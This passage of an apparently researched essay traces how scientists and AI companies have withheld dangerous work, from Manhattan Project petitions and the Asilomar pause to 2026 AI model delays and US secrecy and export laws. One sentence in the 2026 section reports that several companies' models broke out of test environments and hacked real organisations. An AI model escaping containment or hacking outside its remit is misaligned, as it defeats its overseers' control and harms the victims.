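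The panel had just given advice on one of those military problems, yet Oppenheimer later testified that its members "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan". They could not tell whether Japan might surrender without an invasion. They did have practical reasons to doubt a demonstration, since a bomb might fail in front of the people it was meant to impress and America would have only two ready by early August.

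On 21 June the Interim Committee accepted the panel's view on military use. The panel had also recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before it was used and inviting their suggestions. The committee reduced this to a remark for Truman to make to the Soviet leaders at the Potsdam conference in July, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office. Even the scientists with the best access had little effect beyond confirming what the committee had already decided.

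### The Chicago poll

In July 1945 Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Metallurgical Laboratory, to find out what its scientists thought. Daniels wanted to know which of five procedures came closest to their own choice for using any new weapons in the war against Japan. He gave the question to eight section chiefs, who showed it to members of their groups. Each person wrote down the number of an answer and put it in an envelope. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reports the results.

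| Procedure | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the weapon in whatever way would bring a quick surrender at the lowest cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Hold a demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then offer another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
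| Demonstrate the weapon publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Foreign Policy In Focus's *If They'd Listened to the Scientists We Might Not Need to Observe Hiroshima Day* says 250 scientists were asked, which would make the turnout 60 per cent. Daniels estimated it at about two-thirds, not counting the Argonne Laboratory and the Patent Division, which he did not poll. Nobody took a similar poll at Los Alamos. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) notes that the Chicago scientists had finished most of their work by then and had more time for second thoughts.

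Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, added the first two rows together and reported that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. *U.S. News & World Report* later added the second and third rows and found that 72 per cent wanted a demonstration first. Both readings are possible because the most popular answer, a "military demonstration in Japan", could mean an explosion over an empty bay or over a naval base. Two other totals are less ambiguous. Only 13 per cent opposed any military use during the war, and 85 per cent preferred a different course from the one the government took.

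### Szilard's petition

Szilard wanted to make the moral case to Truman directly. On 3 July he circulated *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President* (1945), which asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in the current phase of the war. Fifty-nine people in Chicago signed it. Szilard then weakened it to attract more signatures. The final text of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Seventy people signed, including Szilard and Wigner. At Oak Ridge, at least 67 people signed a separate text that asked for a demonstration of the bomb, and another 18 signed a version dated 13 July.

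Szilard did not expect to change the decision. In his covering letter of 4 July, he wrote that scientists should still go on record, because Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes even though protest was far more dangerous for Germans. Also on 4 July, Groves wrote to Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's science adviser, to ask what Szilard had told him at a meeting in 1943. Dannen (1995), in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*, explains that Groves could have charged Szilard under the Espionage Act if Szilard had disclosed any secret information. Lindemann replied that Szilard had been so careful about security that he was almost rude.

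The army stopped the signing at Oak Ridge because the petition implied that a bomb was nearly ready. At Los Alamos, Teller had a copy but did not circulate it, because Oppenheimer told him scientists had no business applying that kind of political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed of having listened. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), compartmentalisation also reduced the number of possible signers, since many workers did not know they were making a bomb.

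Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to use official channels. He gave the petition to Compton on 19 July, and Compton passed it to Nichols, who sent it to Groves on 25 July. That day, the army issued the order to drop the bomb. Groves held the petition until 1 August, when his office delivered it to Stimson's. Stimson's assistant, George Harrison, put it in a secret file.

Stimson was in Washington that day, according to the diary entry reproduced in Ptak (2008), although both Gest and the museum write that he was still in Europe. He spent part of the day with Harrison and Groves, discussing the physicist Henry Smyth's official history of the project and therefore how much the public could learn about the scientists' work. It is unclear from the entry whether anyone mentioned the petition.

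In a May 1946 memorandum, a War Department officer explained why nobody had sent the petition to the White House. The proper authorities had already settled the question, he wrote, the president was abroad, and the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel. Gest found no sign that Truman ever saw the petition. When Szilard tried to publish it after the war, Groves had it classified as secret, and it stayed secret until 1958. Few of the signers kept working on weapons, because many could not get security clearance and others objected to the work.

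### Why so few left

Joseph Rotblat recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He was writing forty years later, in an article that the museum excerpts as *Rotblat Account*. The remark shocked him because thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany. But he stayed for most of that year because he thought the Germans might still find a short cut. He asked to leave when he learned that they had abandoned their project.

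Security officers then produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that its dates were wrong, and the head of intelligence admitted the file was worthless. Rotblat still had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and to say instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944. OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat* describes him as the only scientist to leave wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons.

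Rotblat's promise not to say why he was leaving mattered because other scientists had also joined the project out of fear of Germany. If he had explained himself, they would have had to consider his argument, but they thought he was leaving for family reasons.

The most common reason colleagues gave Rotblat for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others believed it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to oppose its use after that. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. He may have judged those he knew less well too harshly, since he could not discuss his decision with them at the time.

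Near the end of his life, Richard Feynman recalled that in the rush to finish he had forgotten to think about why he joined. Robert Wilson, who led the physics experiments at Los Alamos, organised a meeting there about the bomb's effect on civilisation, but later said that stopping work had not occurred to him. Oppenheimer argued at the time that the world needed to know about the bomb before it designed the United Nations, so the scientists could treat finishing the bomb as a contribution to peace.

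Resignations would probably not have stopped the project by then. In March 1945 the under secretary of war asked Groves whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb. Groves had heard no such rumours, and they agreed that the work would still need to go ahead after Germany's defeat, even though the race would be over. Groves warned that backing out would ruin the reputation of everyone who had authorised the work. If many leading physicists had left Los Alamos together in December 1944, they might have delayed the plutonium bomb, whose design still had problems. But the uranium bomb was simple enough that the army dropped it without a full test.

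### Fuchs and Hall

After Churchill rejected Bohr's proposal, Einstein suggested to Bohr that they inform leading scientists in other countries themselves. Bohr thought they should obey the wartime security rules and Einstein let the matter drop, but two physicists at Los Alamos broke the rules.

Klaus Fuchs was a communist who had fled Germany in 1933 and joined Peierls's bomb research in Birmingham in 1941. He offered what he knew to Soviet intelligence that year and continued after he moved to New York and then to Los Alamos. In June 1945 he gave his courier a description of the plutonium bomb with its main dimensions. Fuchs, who had refused $1,500 from the courier, confessed in 1950. He said he had had "complete confidence in Russian policy" and had believed that the Western allies were deliberately letting Germany and Russia destroy each other.

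Theodore Hall came to Los Alamos from Harvard at eighteen. In October 1944, while on leave in New York, he approached the Soviets on his own initiative. In a statement published in 1997, he said he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb, particularly if a depression followed the war. He admitted he had been far too sure of himself and had misjudged the Soviet state. The FBI questioned him in 1951 but could not charge him without revealing that it had decoded Soviet telegrams.

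Hall's fear of a monopoly was similar to Bohr's. But Bohr wanted governments to share information in return for controls, whereas Hall gave it to Stalin and got nothing in return. He and Fuchs did not know about each other, so Soviet scientists could compare two independent accounts of the same weapon. They tested a close copy of it in August 1949. Historians often estimate that the spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two, although it still had to find uranium and build the plants.

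Security officials compiled a thick file on Rotblat, who wanted no government to have his work, but Fuchs passed his security checks and was still working on weapons for Britain five years later.

### What the German physicists said in private

Heisenberg and his colleagues claimed after the war that they had been in no hurry to give Hitler a bomb. If that is true, they would be the best example of scientists withholding a weapon from their own state. Some of the evidence comes from Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge where British intelligence held ten German scientists from July 1945 and secretly recorded their conversations. The British government released the transcripts in 1992.

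The ten German scientists held at Farm Hall heard about Hiroshima on the evening of 6 August, and several at first refused to believe it. Otto Hahn, who had not worked on a weapon, taunted the others as second-raters. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested that they had failed because the physicists, on principle, had not wanted to succeed. Hahn said he did not believe that but was thankful they had failed. Max von Laue, who was also held there, later wrote that his colleagues had worked out their version of events at Farm Hall.

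That night Heisenberg told Hahn how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. An explosion takes about 80 doublings, and he assumed that a neutron goes about six centimetres before it splits a nucleus and sends new neutrons off in random directions. After *n* random steps, a traveller is typically √*n* step-lengths from the start, so he calculated

radius = √80 × 6 cm ≈ 54 cm.

Heisenberg assumed that a bomb must be big enough to contain a whole chain reaction of 80 steps, but it needs only the critical mass, about 50 kilograms. He also said that a ball of uranium big enough for all 80 steps would weigh about a ton, when it would really weigh about twelve tons.

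Jeremy Bernstein, a physicist who published an annotated edition of the transcripts, concludes that Heisenberg had never properly understood the bomb. But a week later Heisenberg gave the others a lecture with a much better calculation. The journalist Thomas Powers, who argues that Heisenberg quietly steered the German project away from a weapon, thinks he had understood the physics all along. A German army report from early 1942 had estimated that a bomb would need between 10 and 100 kilograms of fissile material, so somebody in the programme had a reasonable figure. Bohr's unsent letters to Heisenberg, published in 2002, are evidence against Powers's account. Bohr remembered Heisenberg telling him in 1941 that Germany was working on atomic weapons and that he was confident the work could succeed.

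The evidence that German physicists deliberately held back is weak, because nearly all of it comes from men who had a strong reason to claim this after the war. But Heisenberg said at Farm Hall that they would not have had the "moral courage" in 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 workers. A scientist who recommends an enormous project to a dictatorship may have to answer for its failure, so caution could have kept him from pressing for one even if his conscience did not. Officials also depended on physicists to tell them whether a bomb could be built during the war. Frisch and Peierls told the British government that it could, while Heisenberg told Speer that it would take years.

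### The fight over the Atomic Energy Act

In August 1945 the army published Smyth's history. In its closing chapter, *General Summary*, Smyth wrote that the people should decide, through their representatives, what to do about atomic energy. The War Department had already drafted a bill, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced on 3 October. The May-Johnson bill would have given control of atomic energy to a part-time commission on which serving officers could sit, and set severe penalties for breaches of security. May's committee planned only one day of hearings.

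Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos objected that the bill would let the army keep controlling their research in peacetime. But their leaders Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton supported the bill, the first three in a telegram. Herbert Anderson, who had worked with Fermi since 1939, wrote that his confidence in these men was shaken. Protests forced May to reopen the hearings, and on 18 October Szilard and Anderson testified against the bill.

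Local groups of scientists formed a national federation with an office in Washington. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding 2004) describes a movement made up mostly of former Manhattan Project workers. They gave talks, wrote articles and taught nuclear physics to congressmen. Truman lost interest in the May-Johnson bill, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced another that gave control to full-time civilian commissioners.

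McMahon's bill became stricter as it went through Congress. In February 1946 the news broke that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had included a British atomic physicist, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed giving the military a power of review. Scientists and their allies sent large numbers of letters opposing this, and the Senate settled for a military committee that could advise the commission and appeal to the president. Congress also replaced a section on spreading information with one on controlling it. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

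The scientists had more influence over the bill than they had in any of their wartime appeals. They could speak in public and return to universities if they disliked the new arrangements, and the government needed them to keep the laboratories running. Allies in Truman's administration, who distrusted the army for their own reasons, helped them defeat the bill. Both bills left the technology with the state. The Act gave the government ownership of all fissile material and nearly every reactor, and the new commission worked mostly on making more bombs.

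### How far the case carries over to AI

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the political scientist Sophia Hatz reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. She finds agreement among them that AI differs from nuclear technology in several important ways. AI is software, it is advancing unusually fast, private companies lead the work, and it would be harder for inspectors to monitor than uranium. No event has persuaded the world of AI's dangers as Hiroshima did of the bomb's.

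Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful. A failed nuclear policy can serve as a warning, and the history of radical proposals, such as international ownership of all dangerous nuclear plants, can make other ambitious ideas easier to discuss. Neither use requires AI to resemble the bomb closely, but predicting who will control AI does, because the prediction depends on the same causes operating in both cases.

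One of those causes was the war, which made secrecy seem reasonable and resigning look like desertion. AI researchers in peacetime can criticise their employers in newspapers and move to a competitor, though fear of China might have some of the same effects.

The government also paid for almost everything. Szilard could not borrow $2,000 worth of graphite from a company, so the army did not have to go through a private owner to get the physicists' work. Private investors have paid for most frontier AI, so the American government has to buy it or force its owners to supply it. This gives the companies bargaining power that the Chicago laboratory never had, but it helps their staff only when staff and management agree.

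Nuclear weapons had no civilian buyers, whereas an AI company that sells to millions of businesses can afford to refuse the military. But civilian demand also supports rival AI companies, and the military can buy from them instead.

The closest parallel between nuclear weapons and AI is in their materials. Some writers whom Hatz reviews compare advanced chips to uranium, because both are physical and few places can produce them. One group of these writers concedes that chips emit no radiation for an inspector to detect, and that copying a trained model has no direct nuclear equivalent. The Soviet Union needed four years to build a plutonium bomb after Hall and Fuchs described it, but a thief who had the chips to run a model could use its stolen weights the same day.

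In a study of the Manhattan Project that Hatz discusses, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that even security as strict as that at Los Alamos would let the key ideas leak, and that rival AI teams would stay close behind. This conclusion applies to AI better than most, since AI companies have far more open workplaces than Los Alamos did. The history of who controlled the bomb is a weaker guide because it is a single case, as other authors in the review point out, and because the state already owned the laboratories when the scientists began to object.

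## Agreements among researchers to hold results back

If rival AI teams stay as close in progress as Ord expects, one team can delay the others only briefly by withholding a result. A longer delay would require the teams to agree to withhold results. Nuclear physicists failed to reach such an agreement in 1939 but succeeded in 1940. Biologists and AI companies have tried since.

### The unilateralist's curse

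When any one of many people can take a step that affects everybody, the most optimistic of them determines whether it is taken. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates this problem with the case of Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia. In 1859 he imported a dozen or two wild rabbits from England for hunting and "a touch of home". Many other people could have done the same and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

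Their model has *n* groups that could each take the same step, such as publishing a dangerous result. Every group cares only about the common good, and the step has the same true value whoever takes it. Each group estimates that value with a random error, independent of the other groups' errors, and acts if its own estimate is above zero. Suppose the step is really harmful, and each group has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial. The probability that at least one group goes ahead is then

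1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 20 groups each have an independent 5 per cent chance of mistakenly releasing the result, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. With five groups the chance is 23 per cent, and with fifty it is 92 per cent. To bring the risk for 20 groups down to 5 per cent, each could make this mistake only about once in 390 times.

Nobody in the model is selfish, but real groups also compete for credit and money, which makes release more likely. On the other hand, the assumption of independent errors exaggerates the danger, because researchers in one field read the same papers and tend to make the same mistakes. If all 20 groups always reached the same verdict, the risk would be 5 per cent.

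Groups that confer can compare their evidence, so that some of their errors cancel out. They can also agree to follow a common decision even when they still disagree. If the 20 groups voted and all accepted the majority's verdict, a wrong decision would require at least eleven of them to be wrong at once. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is less than one in a billion. Letting one group decide for everyone would cut the risk in the example from 64 per cent to 5 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues show that even an arbitrary rule for choosing who decides, such as picking the tallest person, removes the bias towards action.

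Groups that cannot communicate can still correct for the curse. Each should ask what it would believe if it knew that all the others had decided against release, because its own decision changes the outcome only in that case. In one version of the model, two groups should each act only if the estimated benefit is at least about half the size of a typical estimation error. With four groups, the estimated benefit should be at least as large as a typical error. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse afflicts people who act on their first estimate, not everyone who can act alone.

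Groups find it harder to confer when the dispute is about disclosure, because consulting other groups means revealing the result to them. A rule that everyone must agree before anyone publishes also lets one pessimist block a useful result.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that some historical evidence goes against their advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted to keep them secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. They also suggest that scholars in the past were too deferential, so a bias towards acting alone helped them, whereas scientists today win prizes for originality and may need more restraint.

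### Gene splicing, 1974 to 1975

By 1973 the biologists Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had a practical way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some of their colleagues feared that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. The National Academy of Sciences asked Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, to look into the risk. Berg had already postponed an experiment of his own after a colleague objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that the signers found most worrying.

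Any laboratory with the right materials could have ignored the letter. Cohen had a little control, because other researchers wanted the ring of bacterial DNA that his method used, and he asked recipients not to do certain experiments with it. The moratorium held until February 1975, when about 140 scientists from a dozen or so countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments with a higher estimated risk, and not to do the most dangerous ones.

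In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of America's biomedical research, turned the agreement into rules for its grant holders, and a laboratory that broke them could lose its funding. The institutes relaxed the rules over the following years because the feared accidents did not happen, so nobody can say whether the pause prevented any harm.

The biologists had several advantages over Szilard. They asked for a delay of only months and offered a way to resume work afterward. Few laboratories could yet do the experiments, no company was selling a product that depended on them, and the people asking for restraint were pausing their own research. They also stopped before doing the experiments, so no one had a dangerous result to leak.

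### Bird flu, 2011 to 2012

By 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had each produced a form of the bird flu virus H5N1 that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed from one person to another. Fouchier sent his paper to the journal *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

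The proposal to hold back came from outside the two groups. In December 2011 a panel of experts that advised the US government on biosecurity recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The panel could not enforce this. Either journal could have printed a full paper, and either group could have posted its own online. The reviewers and panel members who had read the manuscripts could have leaked them. Fouchier had also described his main finding at a conference that September, so other laboratories already knew it could be done.

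In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment and later extended it to about a year. The pause did not settle whether the two papers should be published. One compromise would have given the full papers only to scientists and health officials who needed them, but nobody found a workable way to choose these readers or to stop them from passing the papers on. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing in full after a delay, partly because health officials could use the findings to spot dangerous viruses in birds.

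The American panel reviewed revised versions in March. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Fouchier also had to get an export licence from the Dutch government before sending his paper abroad. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June. The dispute had delayed them by about half a year.

### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing English. It published a small version and withheld the largest, saying people might use it to produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others. OpenAI made the decision alone, though it hoped other laboratories would consider similar restraint. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

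Anyone with some skill and enough computing power could defect by training a copy. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said that he had made one and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI's staff and others, the kind of consultation that Bostrom and colleagues recommend. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released their own version, trained with about $50,000 worth of free computing from Google. Leahy's restraint therefore delayed a public copy by at most about two months.

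### Models held back in 2026

Dario Amodei was one of the researchers behind GPT-2 at OpenAI, and by 2026 he was making similar decisions as head of Anthropic. In April, Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it publicly because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations, which could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

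According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In June the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on the partisan website Freedom Bunker, says that a group on the chat service Discord got into Mythos Preview on the first day of its limited release.

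OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. That summer, several companies' models had broken out of their test environments, and some had hacked into real organisations.

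On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced several measures at Anthropic, including a six-week delay to pretraining, the long first stage of training a model. Some headlines merged the measures into a single six-week delay to a release. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better protection for its model weights and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably does what its makers intend. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his statements on releases and internal use.

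| Measure | Who goes without | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Later start to training the next model | Everyone, including Anthropic | Until January at the earliest |
| Pause in general release of new frontier models | The public | Until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse |
| Limited internal use of one frontier model | Some of Anthropic's own staff | While the company tested it and strengthened its controls |
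| Ban on using a new frontier model to make later models more capable | Anthropic's researchers, except for safety work | 14 days after training |

Outsiders can do little to check the training delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone will judge when its security is good enough. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of training and would use its computers for other work in the meantime. But the company had already told investors in its October share prospectus that it had delayed a training run by more than a month, and a false statement there could bring legal trouble. Another commenter thought an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

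Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay seems less substantial given Anthropic's own pace. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a year at the doubled pace would still produce roughly as much improvement as 21 months at the old one.

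Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares closed nearly 16 per cent higher that day, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. The company had released new versions of Fable and Mythos three weeks earlier.

### Who still had the models

In all these 2026 cases the technology stayed with the company that made it. OpenAI's researchers may have persuaded their managers not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but they did not keep it from OpenAI. Anthropic's limit on internal use reversed the situation Vassar and Tegmark imagined, because the company kept a model from some of the people who had helped build it.

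The biologists of 1974 decided for themselves to stop, and each had to keep to that decision in their own lab work. Staff at an AI company can object, and some have signed letters about the pace of AI, but management decides whether to train or release a model.

The companies were not withholding the technology from the state. The British government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 in July, according to Freedom Bunker. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei wants government agencies, or organisations they license, to test frontier models, and wants regulators to have the power to block a model's training, its use inside the company, or its sale. A company that follows this plan gives the state more control over a technology while delaying its release to the public.

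A company that withholds a model from the public loses some sales for a time, but keeps its product and often its best customers. If it refuses the government, it could lose a customer that also makes the law. The 2026 delays are therefore good evidence that companies will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but weak evidence of what they would do if an official demanded the model.

### Getting rivals to follow

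None of these companies had an agreement with its competitors to hold back. Tech Trenches says that Anthropic offered in June to slow down if every rival did the same. Such an offer protects a company from being the only one to slow down, but any rival can defeat it by refusing, as Joliot did in 1939. American competition law also generally forbids rival companies from agreeing to limit what they sell, a difficulty Szilard and Berg did not have.

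Amodei relies instead on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and pressure from recruits, customers and the press leads other companies to copy it. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. In September Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI copied the promise. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises both but says that neither company has given evaluators everything it promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

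The method works best for a company in the lead, and Amodei acknowledges that staying ahead also speeds up everyone else. Google has kept releasing models, and Freedom Bunker counted four in the Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November.

Amodei rejects a complete halt, mainly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, uses hypothetical odds to argue that Anthropic should carry on. If AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but only a 60 per cent chance if somebody else does, then Anthropic would double the chance of a bad outcome by stopping alone.

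The calculation is correct if Anthropic is the safer developer. But the head of every AI company can make the same calculation and assume that his own company is the safest. If five of them do, all five carry on, and most of them must be wrong. This is the unilateralist's curse again, although here the companies misjudge their own carefulness, which outsiders can probably judge better.

### Whether restraint protects the leaders

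Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier company wait before using a significantly more powerful model to build the next one. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the proposed wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait itself.

Critics suspect that such rules would favor the leading companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that only large laboratories can afford the lawyers, so they would write the rules and shut others out. In remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker, he also complains that Amodei says much about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, mentions that people have long accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to benefit a company.

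Anthropic can reply that it is moving more than a hundred employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. The proposed wait would also apply to frontier companies but not to a small start-up that builds on other people's models. Amodei wants individual states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even when they have obeyed every safety rule. These proposals are hard to explain as self-protection, because a company writing the law for its own convenience would normally ask for the opposite.

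Some critics instead accuse Anthropic of falling behind schedule and wanting its competitors to wait for it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it wants to protect a lead. A compulsory wait of two or three months would probably hurt the leader most, since it has the best model to use in developing the next one, and would give the others time to catch up. But new companies could still suffer if the rules required expensive audits from anyone who reached the frontier.

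Zvi supports much of the plan but thinks a company could technically comply with a risk-assessment law without reducing any risk. He says that Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept another for its real decisions.

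## Laws that let a state silence or seize research

Amodei's plan would let regulators block a model. Several laws already let American officials silence researchers or make a company supply what it has, although Congress wrote none of them for AI. Most date from the early Cold War.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 takes effect when someone applies for a patent. An application has to explain the invention well enough for others in the field to build it. Patent Office staff screen applications against a list of sensitive subjects and send those that raise concerns to the armed forces or another agency. If that agency decides disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office issues a secrecy order, which forbids the inventor to disclose the invention and delays the patent. An inventor who breaks the order can lose the patent, be fined $10,000 and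 go to prison for two years.

Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, explains that inventors cannot find out what is on the current list because it is classified too. The most recent edition the government has released in readable form dates from 1971 and includes solar generators and inflatable rafts. According to a Federal Register notice (2025), an order lasts a year, but the agency can keep renewing it by stating that the national interest still requires it.

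The inventor can petition the Patent Office and then appeal to the secretary of commerce, often without knowing what the objection is. She can also claim compensation, but a House committee concluded in 1980 that this right was "more illusory than real". An inventor who has never sold her invention has little evidence of what it would have earned.

Aftergood, in *Invention Secrecy Activity*, publishes the Patent Office's figures:

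| Fiscal year | New orders | New orders on private inventors | In force at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 6,471 |

New secrecy orders rose eightfold in four years, and the navy and air force sponsored most of the 2024 orders. Nearly all concerned inventions by the government or its contractors. Hansen (2026), in *Your patent sucks*, gives a later total of 6,543 orders and reports 18 new ones on private inventors in fiscal 2025. Hansen has been a patent attorney for more than 25 years and has never had to deal with a secrecy order.

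A researcher can avoid the Act by not applying for a patent. AI companies keep their weights and many of their training methods as trade secrets, so the Patent Office never sees them. American law also lets an inventor publish up to a year before applying, so a secrecy order can come after the research is already public. Nestor points out that a reform in force since 2013 widened this exception.

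### Secret from creation

The Atomic Energy Act makes information secret automatically, without a patent application or a government order. It covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissile material, and on using that material to generate energy, unless officials have declassified it. A physicist who works out a new bomb design therefore holds secret information as soon as she writes it down, even if she has never worked for the government. She can be imprisoned for life if she passes it on with intent to harm the United States. She cannot patent a weapon, but she can ask the government for an award.

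Prosecutors rarely use the Act. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis by two researchers from AI safety organisations, explains that a trial can expose more secrets than the original leak. When the government arrested Ben-Ami Kadish in 2008 for giving Israel documents that included nuclear weapons data, it charged him with espionage instead.

Only one court has directly tested the rule that nuclear information is secret from the moment it is created. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the journalist Howard Morland had put together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge forbade publication. The ban lasted about six months, until a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information and the government dropped the case before any higher court had ruled on it.

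A court order that stops someone from publishing is a prior restraint, and American judges presume it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, which Ellsberg had leaked. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The judge in the *Progressive* case thought a bomb design met this test.

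People who sign secrecy agreements have much less protection. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a book that Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published without submitting it for review, although the government did not claim that the book contained secrets. A scientist who accepts a security clearance therefore gives up the right to publish without government review, which an outsider with the same knowledge keeps.

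### Export licences for knowledge

The State Department keeps a list of weapons and related technical data, and the Commerce Department keeps another of civilian items with military uses. Sending listed knowledge abroad may require a licence. Explaining it to a foreign student in an American laboratory can count as exporting it to her country. A researcher who fails to get a licence receives no compensation. Courts cannot review the State Department's decision to list an item, although they can consider whether the rules violate the Constitution.

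In 2009 a judge sentenced J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, to four years in prison for letting a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work on an air force project to improve drones. He would have had a strong defence if the work had been ordinary basic research meant for publication, because the export rules exempt most such research and anything already public.

The exemption for public knowledge has an odd effect on AI. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. So a company that could not send a model's weights to one foreign customer could have published them for everyone. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

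### Orders to supply

Secrecy orders and export controls can keep a technology from outsiders but cannot make its owner hand it over, though the Defense Production Act of 1950 might. The act lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work, and the Defense Department has estimated that it places about 300,000 such orders a year. The president can also make a company accept a contract and can allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he chooses. The government has hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War.

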